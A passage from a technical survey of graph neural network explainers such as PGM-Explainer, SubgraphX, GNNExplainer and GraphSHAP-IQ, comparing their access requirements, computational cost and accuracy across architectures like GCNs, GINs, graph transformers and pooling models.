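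PGM-Explainer first collects data by perturbing each node's features with some fixed probability, running the GNN on the altered graph, and repeating this many times. In the version that Vu and Thai tested, perturbing a node means replacing its features with the average over all nodes. For node classification, the explainer records in each round whether it perturbed each node and whether the GNN's prediction for that node changed significantly. It does this only for nodes within L steps of the target, where L is the number of GNN layers. For graph classification, it records which nodes it perturbed and whether the prediction for the whole graph changed.

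The second step discards variables that don't matter while keeping the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables whose values, once known, make all the others irrelevant to the target. Finding the blanket exactly can take a very large number of statistical tests, so PGM-Explainer instead keeps every variable that is statistically dependent on the target, plus every variable that is dependent on one of those. Vu and Thai prove that this larger set contains the whole blanket if some Bayesian network captures exactly the independences in the data.

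The third step fits a Bayesian network, which links variables with arrows and gives the probability of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. PGM-Explainer searches for the network with the best BIC score, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus (log n)/2 for each parameter, where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the penalty is about 3.5 per parameter, so an extra arrow has to raise the log-likelihood by more than that for each parameter it adds.

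The resulting Bayesian network gives more information than a list of important nodes. In Vu and Thai's example, a GNN classifies a node E in a five-node motif. The Bayesian network puts the probability of the predicted class at 47.2% without any information about E's neighbourhood, and at 65.8% given what happened at a neighbouring node A. Such a network can also represent a node that matters only when another one is present, which LIME's bar chart could not do for the words "not bad".

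PGM-Explainer is close to model-agnostic in the strict sense, since it uses the number of layers only to narrow its search. But a query is informative only if the perturbation changes the input. In the version of BA-Shapes where every node has the same features, replacing a node's features with the average across nodes changes nothing. The user would have to choose another perturbation, such as setting the features to zero, and that choice may affect which nodes look important.

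### SubgraphX

The methods described so far score nodes or edges and build an explanation from the highest-scoring ones. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, score whole subgraphs instead. Their method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs, which they regard as easier for people to understand.

It searches with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs. The search starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. A round ends when the subgraph is small enough. At each step, the method chooses the removal a that maximises

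$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a) \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(a_k)}}{1 + C(a)}.$$

Q(a) is the average score of the final subgraphs the search has reached so far through removal a, R(a) is the score of the subgraph immediately after that removal, and C(a) is the number of times the search has chosen a. The first term favours removals that have led to high scores before, the second favours promising removals that the search has rarely tried, and λ sets the balance between them. Yuan and colleagues run 20 rounds, consider at most 12 removals per step and return the best small subgraph.

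The score R is a Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the players join the team one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins. For a set of players P, the value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!} \big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big).$$

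The sum runs over every group S that could already be on the team when i joins, and the fraction is the probability that S is that group. In SubgraphX, f is the GNN's predicted probability, the candidate subgraph is one player, and each remaining node is another.

In the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, either group is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". Suppose the probability is 0.1 with neither group and 0.9 with one or both. With each group treated as a player, the first to join raises the probability by 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each group comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4, whereas Fid+ would give each a score of 0. However, the Shapley values don't show whether one group is enough or both are needed. If the GNN needed both, the second to join would add 0.8, and each would again get 0.4.

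According to Yuan and colleagues, the Shapley value is the only way to divide the winnings that satisfies four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total;
- interchangeable players get equal shares;
- a player who never makes a difference gets nothing;
- when two games are added together, so are each player's shares.

These conditions make the division fair, but the explanation also depends on what the GNN predicts when some of the nodes are missing. The conditions don't cover those predictions, so the claim that they can guarantee correct and fair explanations is too strong.

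An exact calculation has to consider every possible group of remaining nodes, and 20 nodes form more than a million groups. SubgraphX instead samples 100 random groups, drawn only from nodes within L steps of the candidate subgraph, where L is again the number of GNN layers. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero rather than deleting the nodes, and leaves the edges in place, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. The GNN therefore never has to process a fractional edge.

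Yuan and colleagues say that SubgraphX treats the GNN as a black box and needs only its inputs and outputs. But it also uses the number of layers to limit which nodes it samples, a shortcut they elsewhere describe as using information about the architecture. The method can do without this information. On 50 molecules, a slower version that sampled from all the nodes reached a fidelity of 0.53, against 0.55 for SubgraphX.

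### Other methods, and a comparison

Gradient methods need about the same access as GNNExplainer but use the gradient itself as the explanation. *PyG 2.0* (2025), the paper on the current generation of PyTorch Geometric, describes a wrapper that gives the GNN an extra input, an edge mask filled with ones, so that Captum, a general explanation library, can compute gradients for edges as well as features. Decomposition methods need deeper access to the model. According to Yuan and colleagues, they split the prediction into parts and trace these back layer by layer to the input.

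Like PGM-Explainer, GraphLIME (Huang and colleagues, 2020) follows LIME in fitting a simple model to the GNN's behaviour around one input. Gem (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) measures how the GNN's loss changes when an edge is removed, and uses these measurements to train a separate network that produces explanations. Neither GraphLIME nor Gem needs gradients from the GNN.

Some explainers work on only one family of models. For example, PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain* module includes an explainer that uses attention weights as edge scores, so it requires a GNN with attention layers.

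| Method | Queries | Gradients | Embeddings | Fractional edges | Assumptions about architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | One per step | Yes | No | Yes | Message passing along edges that a mask can weaken |
| PGExplainer, in training | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes | As for GNNExplainer, plus an encoder that produces node embeddings |
| PGExplainer, after training | One run of the encoder | No | Yes | No | The same encoder as in training |
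| PGM-Explainer | Many | No | No | No | Number of layers, to narrow the search |
| SubgraphX | Many | No | No | No | Number of layers, to narrow the search |
| Gradients for edges | One | Yes | No | Edge weights, all set to 1 | Output that varies smoothly with edge weights |
| Attention weights | One | No | No | No | Attention layers |

All the methods in the table except the last apply to several architectures, which is the loose sense of "model-agnostic". Only PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX also come close to the strict sense.

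### Graph transformers

Graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other, formally fit the three message-passing steps that GNNExplainer requires. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a transformer's attention is message passing on a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes. A GAT is then a transformer in which each node attends only to its neighbours.

But these messages don't follow the edges of the input graph. Molecules in BBBP, one of the datasets Yuan and colleagues used to test SubgraphX, average about 24 atoms and 26 bonds. A graph transformer passes messages between all 276 pairs of atoms in such a molecule, and a mask over the bonds covers fewer than a tenth of those pairs.

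The bonds still influence the prediction, but in another way. As *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains, global attention discards the graph structure, so developers have to add it back. One common way is to give each node a positional encoding, a list of numbers that describes its location in the graph. These numbers often come from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges. If the software computes the encodings before the explainer applies its mask, weakening a bond doesn't change them, just as it doesn't change the distances in a position-aware GNN.

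Many designs combine a message-passing branch with a global attention branch in every layer. An explainer might then mask only the message-passing branch, as PyTorch Geometric would if the attention branch lay outside its MessagePassing class. Version 2.7.0 of the library also estimates how far information can travel by counting MessagePassing layers, and it can set the weight of everything further away to zero. In a model with two such layers, the explanation of a node's label could leave out everything more than two steps away, even if the attention branch had brought in the decisive information from further away.

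In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) combined the attention weights from all layers and heads to trace how information flowed between nodes. When the model could attend to any node, the pattern of flow tended not to correlate with the input graph. They also found that different transformer variants could perform similarly on some datasets while using distinct patterns. An explanation made up only of input edges can't show these differences.

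Learning a mask through gradients can also be difficult, even when attention does follow the edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) reports that CF-GNNExplainer, which learns a mask that changes the prediction instead of preserving it, was often unstable during optimisation on a GAT and a graph transformer. The gradient reaches the mask easily in a GCN, where the adjacency matrix enters each layer linearly, but in attention-based models it has to pass through nonlinear functions first. The paper's own mask-based method remained stable on both the GAT and the graph transformer, so attention makes a mask harder to learn but not impossible.

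Query-based methods avoid these problems because they don't require knowledge of how information travels. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which estimates Shapley values for nodes and their interactions, treats a small graph transformer trained on molecules as a black box and produces explanations for it. This qualitative case study shows that such a method can run on a transformer, but it doesn't measure how accurate the explanations are.

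### Hierarchical pooling

Some GNNs for whole graphs shrink the graph between layers by merging groups of nodes into supernodes. *Hierarchical Pooling for Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If the matrix S records which node goes into which supernode, the new features are $H' = S^T H$ and the new adjacency matrix is $A' = S^T A S$. For example, if four nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3–4, merging the first two and the last two turns the edge between 2 and 3 into a link of weight 1 between the two supernodes. The other two edges end up inside the supernodes.

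*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), a general theory of GNN layers, treats hierarchical pooling as a "partial exception" because it changes the set of nodes on which the next layer operates. Ying and colleagues, however, cite a hierarchical pooling model among the GNNs that GNNExplainer can handle. Their claim is reasonable in principle, because GNNExplainer masks the adjacency matrix. If the mask gives the edge between nodes 2 and 3 a weight of 0.5, the pooling formula gives the link between their supernodes a weight of 0.5 too. The calculation remains differentiable as long as the assignment matrix S does.

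PyTorch Geometric's version masks messages instead, which doesn't work for layers after pooling. Its mask has one entry for each original edge, but those layers have a different set of edges. After allowing for self-loops, the library raises an error if the number of mask entries doesn't match the number of edges in a layer. A developer can switch off masking for the later layers, but the explainer then masks messages only before pooling. The published algorithm can therefore handle some models that the library's version can't.

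Pooling that selects some nodes and drops the rest is harder for any gradient method. The gradient describes small changes in the mask, which usually leave the selection unchanged, so it can't show whether a larger change would have led the GNN to keep different nodes. In other models, the clusters don't depend on the mask. *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies tumours from gene activity using networks with tens of thousands of nodes, and fixes the clusters before training to keep the computation manageable. Masking an edge in such a model can't show whether that edge helped to determine the clusters.

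PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX can query a pooling model like any other. But SubgraphX's shortcut of counting layers to decide which nodes to sample is less reliable here, because distant nodes can affect each other once pooling makes them or their supernodes neighbours. The layer count then underestimates how far a subgraph's influence extends, so sampling from the whole graph is safer.

### Heterogeneous graphs

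A heterogeneous graph has several types of nodes or edges, such as authors, papers and venues in a citation network. Many GNNs for these graphs use meta-paths, which are sequences of types. For example, the meta-path author–paper–author links co-authors. The model may process each meta-path separately, then combine the results with attention.

*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) describes the common shortcut of collapsing all the types into a single graph and running an ordinary explainer on it. If two authors have written a paper together and also publish at the same venue, a high score for the link between them in the collapsed graph doesn't show whether the model relied on the paper or the venue. The paper warns that such explanations can be hard to interpret at the level of meta-paths and may fail basic checks of faithfulness. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiSE*, similarly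 argue that existing explanations don't reflect the hierarchy of meanings in these models. Das and Heindorf (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, add that existing post-hoc methods handle node types but not the nodes' features, such as a paper's keywords. All three papers propose their own methods, and stressing these gaps helps justify them.

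GNNExplainer's mathematics allows for typed edges, with a separate mask for each type, and PyTorch Geometric and DGL both have versions for heterogeneous graphs. These versions require more of the model. PyTorch Geometric looks for a dictionary of layers labelled by edge type and attaches a mask to each layer, so a model organised differently gets no masks. DGL provides heterogeneous versions of both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. When a user asked on DGL's forum, in the thread *HeteroGNNExplainer with HeteroGraphConv*, how to explain a model built from the library's own heterogeneous layers, the answer was to modify the model's class to use edge weights.

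*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* offers a different solution, a protocol called MetaXplain, which applies ordinary explainers separately to the graph that each meta-path defines, without changing the trained model. Users still have to know which meta-paths the model was built on, and they can't get that from a list of inputs and outputs.

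## How much extra computation does generality require?

A GAT computes its attention weights while making a prediction, so an explainer that uses them as edge scores adds almost no work. An explainer for many architectures can't rely on such weights being available, so it has to change the graph and run the GNN again, usually many times.

Trying every possible explanation takes too long, because each additional edge doubles the number of subsets. If one run of the GNN takes a millisecond, checking all 1,048,576 subsets of 20 edges takes about 17 minutes, and checking all subsets of 40 edges takes about 35 years. General explainers therefore approximate, and the amount of computation they need depends on the approximation method.

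### Counting runs of the model

Each step of gradient descent in GNNExplainer takes one forward pass, which computes the GNN's prediction from a graph, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Explaining 1,000 predictions with 100 steps each therefore takes 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes.

SubgraphX needs no backward passes, but it needs many forward passes. Each Shapley sample takes two, one with the candidate subgraph and one without, so scoring 100 candidates with 100 samples each takes 20,000 forward passes to explain a single prediction. A single descent of nine steps can involve 108 candidates, since there are up to 12 removals to consider at each step.

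The table gives the cost of explaining N predictions. The right-hand column is an illustration with round numbers, not a measurement.

| Method | Passes through the GNN | Illustration for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | N forward and backward | 1,000 forward and backward |
| GNNExplainer, T steps | N × T forward and backward | T = 100: 100,000 forward and backward |
| PGM-Explainer, q perturbed graphs | N × q forward | q = 1,000: 1 million forward |
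| SubgraphX, c candidates and s samples | N × 2 × c × s forward | c = s = 100: 20 million forward |
| Exact Shapley values, n nodes | N × 2^n forward | n = 20: about 1 billion forward |
| PGExplainer, J training examples and R rounds | J × R forward and backward, then N forward | J = 300, R = 30: 9,000 forward and backward, then 1,000 forward |

The PGExplainer row assumes one sampled graph per example in each round. The computation needed for training doesn't depend on N, so PGExplainer's total looks low here. For a single prediction, PGExplainer would need 90 times as much computation as GNNExplainer under the same settings.

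### Measured times

Akkas (2024) introduced GNNShap and timed it against other explainers on one Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card. Each explained a two-layer GCN's predictions for 100 nodes. The datasets included Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, and two Coauthor networks linking coauthors in computer science (18,333 people) and physics (34,493 people). GNNShap and GraphSVX both estimate Shapley values by sampling.

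| Seconds for 100 nodes | Cora | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer, 200 steps | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| PGExplainer (training in brackets) | 0.40 (22.5) | 6.8 (1,832) | 16.8 (1,607) |
| PGM-Explainer | 734 | 8,118 | 16,959 |
| GraphSVX | 908 | 1,669 | 4,057 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 6.7 | 19 | 46 |

GNNExplainer's running time hardly changes between datasets because it always runs 200 steps of about 5 milliseconds each. PGM-Explainer's time rises from 12 minutes on Cora to 4.7 hours on Coauthor-Physics. Akkas left SubgraphX out of the comparison after it took more than 6,000 seconds on 15 Cora nodes, each with fewer than 50 edges around it. SubgraphX therefore took over 400 seconds per node, compared with about one second for GNNExplainer.

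PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX are also the two explainers that come closest to needing only inputs and outputs. GNNShap's times suggest that strict generality need not be slow, since its Shapley estimates also come from the GNN's predictions alone. On Cora, GNNShap finished 14 times faster than GNNExplainer, even though it sampled a million altered graphs in all and GNNExplainer took 20,000 steps.

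GNNShap's samples don't depend on one another, so the graphics card can process large batches of them at once. When Akkas ran the same samples one at a time, they took 519 seconds instead of 6.7. GNNExplainer can't batch its 200 steps because each step starts from the mask that the previous one produced. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to the waiting time on one's own hardware. It is more useful for estimating what explanations will cost the bank that rents its fraud detector through a web interface, since the bank may have to pay for each of the 10,000 queries behind every explanation.

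Sampling becomes harder as the neighbourhood grows. On a graph of Reddit posts, where the GNN drew on an average of 7,238 edges per prediction, GNNShap took 178 seconds to explain its predictions for 100 nodes and GNNExplainer took 102. PGM-Explainer and GraphSVX hadn't finished after five hours.

Spending more time doesn't always produce a better explanation. Gradients took less than a hundredth of GNNExplainer's time on all six main datasets in these tests, yet had better average Fid+ and Fid− scores on every one. Anyone who can compute gradients should probably try them before optimising a mask.

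### Paying once for many explanations

PGExplainer and Gem each train a network to produce explanations, which spreads the computation used in training over many predictions. Luo and colleagues found that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer on an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super, excluding PGExplainer's training time. They defend the exclusion by showing that the explainer works fairly well after training on a handful of examples, but a user still has to wait for that training.

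The timings from Akkas allow a fairer comparison. On Cora, PGExplainer needed 22.5 seconds of training and then saved about 0.96 seconds per node compared with GNNExplainer, so it was faster overall after 24 nodes. On Coauthor-CS, it needed 1,832 seconds of training and saved 0.90 seconds per node, so it was faster overall only after about 2,000 nodes. An auditor checking 50 decisions of a model like that one would finish sooner with GNNExplainer, but a bank that explains every flagged transaction might pass 2,000 within days and then spend less total time with PGExplainer.

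PGExplainer has to be trained again whenever the target model changes. If a bank retrains its fraud detector every week, PGExplainer saves time overall only if the time it saves on that week's explanations exceeds its training time.

Lin, Lan and Li (2021) report in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* that Gem explains predictions up to 110 times faster than earlier methods. On BA-Shapes, using an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, GNNExplainer took 265.2 milliseconds per prediction, PGExplainer 6.7 and Gem 0.5. By these times, Gem was about 530 times faster than GNNExplainer, which exceeds the reported maximum, and 13 times faster than PGExplainer.

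These times again leave out Gem's preparation. Measuring each edge's effect on the GNN's loss took 90 seconds for 1,000 molecules, and training on 1,015 molecules took another 5.67 seconds. If GNNExplainer needed as long for a molecule as for a BA-Shapes node, Gem's total time would match GNNExplainer's after roughly 360 explanations.

Gem takes little computation to run, and preparing it requires only the GNN's outputs and the true labels. But once trained, Gem computes explanations from the input graph alone, without running the target GNN. If the bank updates its fraud detector and forgets to retrain Gem, the explanations will stay the same, with no sign in the output that they describe the old model.

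### One explainer for many tasks

Many GNNs make several predictions from the same embeddings. In PPI, a dataset of interactions between proteins, each protein has 121 yes-or-no labels for different functions. PGExplainer learns to preserve one prediction, so explaining all the labels would require training 121 explainers.

*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes TAGE, which trains a single explainer for all of a model's tasks. TAGE splits the target model into a GNN that produces embeddings and a small classifier for each task, then trains the explainer on the GNN without any classifier. In each round of training, it draws random weights for the dimensions of the embedding and learns to pick a subgraph whose embedding matches that of the full graph on the heavily weighted dimensions. To explain a particular task later, TAGE computes the gradient of that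 task's classifier with respect to the embedding. The gradient shows which dimensions the classifier relies on, so TAGE uses it in place of the random weights.

On an Nvidia V100, GNNExplainer took 20,040 seconds to explain one PPI task. PGExplainer took 7,117 seconds to train and 427 to explain the task. TAGE took 1,405 seconds to train and 583 to explain it, so it was 3.8 times faster than PGExplainer overall, but slower once both had been trained. TAGE's overall advantage grows with more tasks because, unlike PGExplainer, it doesn't have to be retrained for each one. Xie and colleagues estimate that explaining all 121 tasks would take 28 days with GNNExplainer, 10.7 days with PGExplainer and 0.83 days with TAGE.

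TAGE requires a model that can be split into an embedding part and classifiers, and it needs access to the embeddings and the classifiers' gradients. The bank could add a new task without retraining the explainer, but would have to retrain it after replacing the embedding part.

### Using what is known about the architecture

Knowing how information moves through the model can also save work. GNNShap leaves out edges whose messages can't reach the target node within the model's number of layers. For example, a message along an edge between two of the outermost nodes in the neighbourhood would need one more layer. This cut the average number of edges to consider from 124 to 46 on Cora, and from 7,374 to 948 on a network of Facebook pages. GNNShap also skips running the GNN when a sample leaves the target with no incoming edges, since the prediction is then already known. This saved more than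 a fifth of the runs.

These shortcuts rely on the number of layers and assume that information travels only along edges. They are valid for a GAT, which GNNShap explained in 9.1 seconds on Cora, compared with 6.7 for the GCN. In a graph transformer, the discarded edges could matter, so a user would have to switch off the pruning and accept a slower search. Akkas also covers only node classification and acknowledges that the sampling does not guarantee the accuracy of the Shapley values.

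*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further into the model. It explains what a GNN would predict at a chosen layer if that layer were connected directly to the final classifier. An analyst can use this to find the layer at which a prediction goes wrong. SliceGX uses derivatives to find nodes whose input features strongly influence other nodes' representations at that layer. It also favours nodes surrounded by dissimilar representations, to avoid a one-sided explanation. It adds nodes in pairs, always choosing the pair that most raises the combined score, and then runs the GNN to check the resulting subgraph.

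Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best explanation by this score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They also prove that their shortcut can guarantee at least half the best possible score. This guarantee covers influence and diversity, not fidelity. In tests on 100 nodes with a three-layer GCN, SliceGX was 6 to 55 times faster than the other explainers, counting any time needed to train them.

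On Amazon, a network of 1.6 million products and 264 million edges, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX both exceeded a 24-hour limit. GNNExplainer's failure is surprising, because Akkas ran it on another product network, with 124 million edges, in 97 seconds for 100 nodes. That test used a two-layer GCN and capped the number of neighbours. Akkas also extracted each node's neighbourhood first, whereas PyTorch Geometric's version runs on the full graph. These differences may account for much of the gap, so exceeding a time limit in one paper is weak evidence that the algorithm itself is slow.

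SliceGX has to separate the original model's layers and differentiate through them, which the bank couldn't do through a web interface, although Yu and colleagues say it can treat the model as a black box. They also tested it on a GIN and a GAT, so it does work on several message-passing architectures.

### Exact answers from limited reach

The most striking saving comes from GraphSHAP-IQ, which Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use to compute exact values instead of estimates. They measure the contribution of groups of nodes as well as single ones. The basic quantity is the Möbius interaction of a set of nodes S, the part of the model's score that S contributes only as a whole:

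$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \nu(T).$$

Here ν(T) is the score when only the nodes in T keep their features and all others receive the average features of the graph.

For the molecule with two nitro groups, the interaction between the groups shows whether one is enough or the model needs both, which the Shapley values couldn't show. If one is enough, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the negative value means the groups are redundant. If the model needs both, it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8.

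Computing every interaction among n nodes normally takes 2^n runs of the GNN. Muschalik and colleagues avoid most of them when the GNN sums or averages its final node representations and then applies a linear output layer. The score is then a sum with one term per node, apart from a constant, and each term depends only on the nodes within ℓ steps, where ℓ is the number of layers. Two nodes that never fall within ℓ steps of the same node never appear in the same term, so their interaction is exactly zero. GraphSHAP-IQ only has to run the GNN on sets that fit inside a single neighbourhood $N_i$, and the number of runs is at most

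$$\sum_i 2^{|N_i|}.$$

If a graph has 30 nodes in a row and the model has one layer, each neighbourhood has at most three nodes, so the calculation takes at most 30 × 2^3 = 240 model runs. With two layers, each neighbourhood has at most five nodes, and the bound is 30 × 2^5 = 960 runs. Without using these limits on neighbourhood size, the calculation would take 2^30 runs, or about a billion. For a real molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs.

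GraphSHAP-IQ's advantage shrinks as the GNN gains layers. On the mutagenicity dataset from the original GNNExplainer experiments, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 100,000 for one-layer GNNs, 10,000 for two layers and 100 for three. Dense graphs are a problem even with a single layer, since a node with 23 neighbours has 2^24, or about 17 million, subsets in its neighbourhood. For such cases, Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximate version that ignores interactions among large groups.

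GraphSHAP-IQ works on GCNs, GATs and GINs and needs no gradients. The bank could use it on a rented model if the provider disclosed the number of layers, confirmed that the final stages were linear, and returned raw scores instead of probabilities. It cannot handle models with a more complicated output stage. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear output layer of a two-layer GCN with a small neural network, interactions appeared between nodes that shared no neighbourhood. They warn that SubgraphX and similar methods implicitly treat such interactions as negligible. GraphSHAP-IQ would also save no computation on a graph transformer, because every node's neighbourhood would be the whole graph.

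*TN-SHAP-G* keeps the target model a black box but gives up exactness. It queries the model on a sample of altered graphs, trains a surrogate on the outputs and computes Shapley values from the surrogate. For proteins with 100 to 620 nodes, it used 20 to 40 samples per node, so the largest graph required about 24,800. To keep the surrogate small, the method merged the nodes of each protein into 12 to 18 groups. On larger graphs, it also calculated pairwise interactions only for nodes joined by an edge, so it would miss redundancy between two distant parts of a graph when either alone is enough for the prediction.

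## Does one explainer work equally well on different architectures?

A NeurIPS reviewer of GNNExplainer asked whether a method that can be applied to another GNN would also explain it accurately. Longa and colleagues tested this for twelve explainers in a 2025 *ACM Computing Surveys* study and found large differences between architectures. The cause of these differences is harder to identify, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by learning different patterns. An explainer's score may therefore drop because of the explainer, the network or the way the score is calculated.

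### Eight architectures and six datasets

Longa and colleagues tested the GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, along with four other architectures:

- Chebyshev networks, in which a single layer can combine information from several steps away;
- GraphConv, which sums the neighbours' representations and applies separate weights to the node itself;
- MinCutPool, which merges nodes into clusters between GCN layers;
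- Set2Set, which has GCN layers but uses a recurrent network, instead of a plain sum or average, to pool the nodes into one vector.

The explainers were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX, RG-Explainer (which uses reinforcement learning to build a subgraph step by step), and seven methods based on gradients or on the network's final node representations.

All six datasets are synthetic, so each comes with an expected explanation. Four involve classifying whole graphs:

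- Grid: does a random graph contain a three-by-three grid?
- Grid-House: does it contain both a grid and a house, or only one of them?
- Stars: does it contain one star-shaped motif, two, or more?
- House-Color: is the one house with a uniform colour blue or green?

The other two involve classifying nodes. One is BA-Shapes, and the other, Infection, asks how far a node is from the nearest infected node.

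Longa and colleagues required at least 95% training accuracy, because explaining a network that has learned nothing sensible would be pointless. They explained correct predictions on the training data. For whole graphs, their fidelity score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For nodes, they used sufficiency alone, because removing the explanation might remove the node whose label needs explaining.

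### Easy and hard architectures

In graph classification, GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average, by both plausibility and fidelity. GIN was the hardest on every dataset except Stars, where MinCutPool was the hardest.

The order changed in node classification, where GIN had the highest fidelity and GraphSAGE the highest plausibility. Chebyshev networks were the hardest to explain overall, which Longa and colleagues attribute to the longer reach of their layers. GIN went from last to first in fidelity when the task changed, so how hard an architecture is to explain is not fixed.

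An average over explainers is also a poor guide to any particular one. On BA-Shapes, Grad-CAM, which weights a node's final representation by gradients, had a plausibility of 0.97 to 1.00 on the Chebyshev network, which the average makes look difficult, but only 0.30 to 0.61 on the GCN.

The final pooling step matters too. On Grid, the GCN and Set2Set networks had the same number and size of GCN layers and differed only in how they pooled the nodes. GNNExplainer's fidelity on graphs containing a grid was 0.58 for the GCN and 0.05 for Set2Set. Longa and colleagues suggest that nonlinear pooling is harder to explain, but this pattern didn't hold on Stars, where GNNExplainer's best result was higher for Set2Set (0.86) than for the GCN (0.71).

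### Were explainers designed around the GCN?

GIN's poor results in graph classification puzzled Longa and colleagues, because their version of GIN was about as simple as a GCN. They conjecture that researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCNs, which may have biased the methods towards that architecture. They did not test this, which would require, for example, tuning the same explainers on GINs and checking whether the order of the architectures reverses.

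The premise is plausible. The survey by Yuan and colleagues used only a GCN, and the practice persists. *From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) uses a GCN for the main tests of an explainer based on a language model and leaves other architectures to an appendix.

But the detailed results from Longa and colleagues don't fit the conjecture very well. The table shows GNNExplainer's scores for whichever class it explained best.

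| Dataset | Plausibility, GCN | Plausibility, GIN | Fidelity, GCN | Fidelity, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Grid-House | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Stars | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| House-Color | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

GNNExplainer had higher fidelity on the GIN than on the GCN for three of the four datasets. SubgraphX had higher plausibility on the GIN for all four, though by only 0.01 on Stars. Any bias towards GCNs is therefore not consistent across these two explainers' results.

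Other methods lowered GIN's average. On the Grid dataset, the plausibility of CAM, which scores nodes from their final representations, fell from 0.84 on the GCN to 0.21 on GIN. Two other methods, which compute gradients for edges, have no results on GIN, presumably because the GIN layer didn't accept edge weights, so the averages for the two architectures cover different sets of explainers. One of these two methods scored 0.95 for plausibility on Grid with the GCN.

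On Grid, Grid-House and Stars, these edge-gradient methods had results for every network except GIN and MinCutPool, the only two architectures that ever ranked hardest in graph classification. This could be a coincidence. Ranking the architectures using only explainers that ran on all of them would help to show whether it is.

### Consistent scores can be consistently poor

In graph classification, SubgraphX had the best average plausibility and fidelity across architectures. On House-Color, its plausibility stayed between 0.75 and 0.92 across all eight architectures and both classes. This consistency would be useful to anyone who expects to change architectures.

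SubgraphX didn't do as well on every task. On Stars, its plausibility ranged from 0.37 to 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. On BA-Shapes, it was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every architecture. In node classification, GNNExplainer was the best on average instead.

PGM-Explainer was even more consistent, but it never did better than guessing. Its plausibility was between 0.48 and 0.50 for every architecture on all four graph datasets. One reason may be that its perturbations can change nothing when all nodes have the same features, but this can't be the whole reason, because the nodes in House-Color have different colours. An explainer that needs little more than a GNN's inputs and outputs evidently isn't guaranteed to give useful explanations.

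PGExplainer has results on House-Color for only two of the eight architectures. Longa and colleagues discarded any mask whose largest and smallest weights differed by less than 0.001, which removed its explanations for the other six. On Set2Set, one of the remaining two, its plausibility was 0.99 for green houses and 0.03 for blue ones.

### Two explanations of the same network

Some of the variation must come from the explainers, because they can disagree about a single network. Longa and colleagues trained a GIN on Stars and examined its predictions for graphs with two stars. CAM always gave the centre of a star the highest importance. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the node features move from zero to their actual values, gave the centre little importance. The two explainers had almost the same plausibility (0.81 for CAM and 0.84 for integrated gradients) and fidelity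 (0.73 and 0.72).

Longa and colleagues consider both masks reasonable ways to identify a star. The masks may differ because CAM measures importance at the end of the computation, when the centre has already collected messages from all its neighbours, while integrated gradients measures it at the input, where the information is still spread across the star. If so, both could be accurate about different stages of the same computation. But a reader who saw only one mask might draw the wrong conclusion about whether the centre matters, and neither score would reveal the mistake.

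### Networks that learned something else

In other cases the network is the more likely cause. Longa and colleagues gave the networks trained on Stars only the expected explanations, which were graphs of one, two, three or four separate stars. Every network put all four graphs in the class for three or more stars, so one star alone was not enough to make any of them predict "one star".

Isolated stars look unlike the training graphs, so these errors don't show exactly what the networks relied on. But they do make the expected explanation a poor standard for this dataset, because an explainer that marked only the stars would score perfectly on plausibility while leaving out something the network needed.

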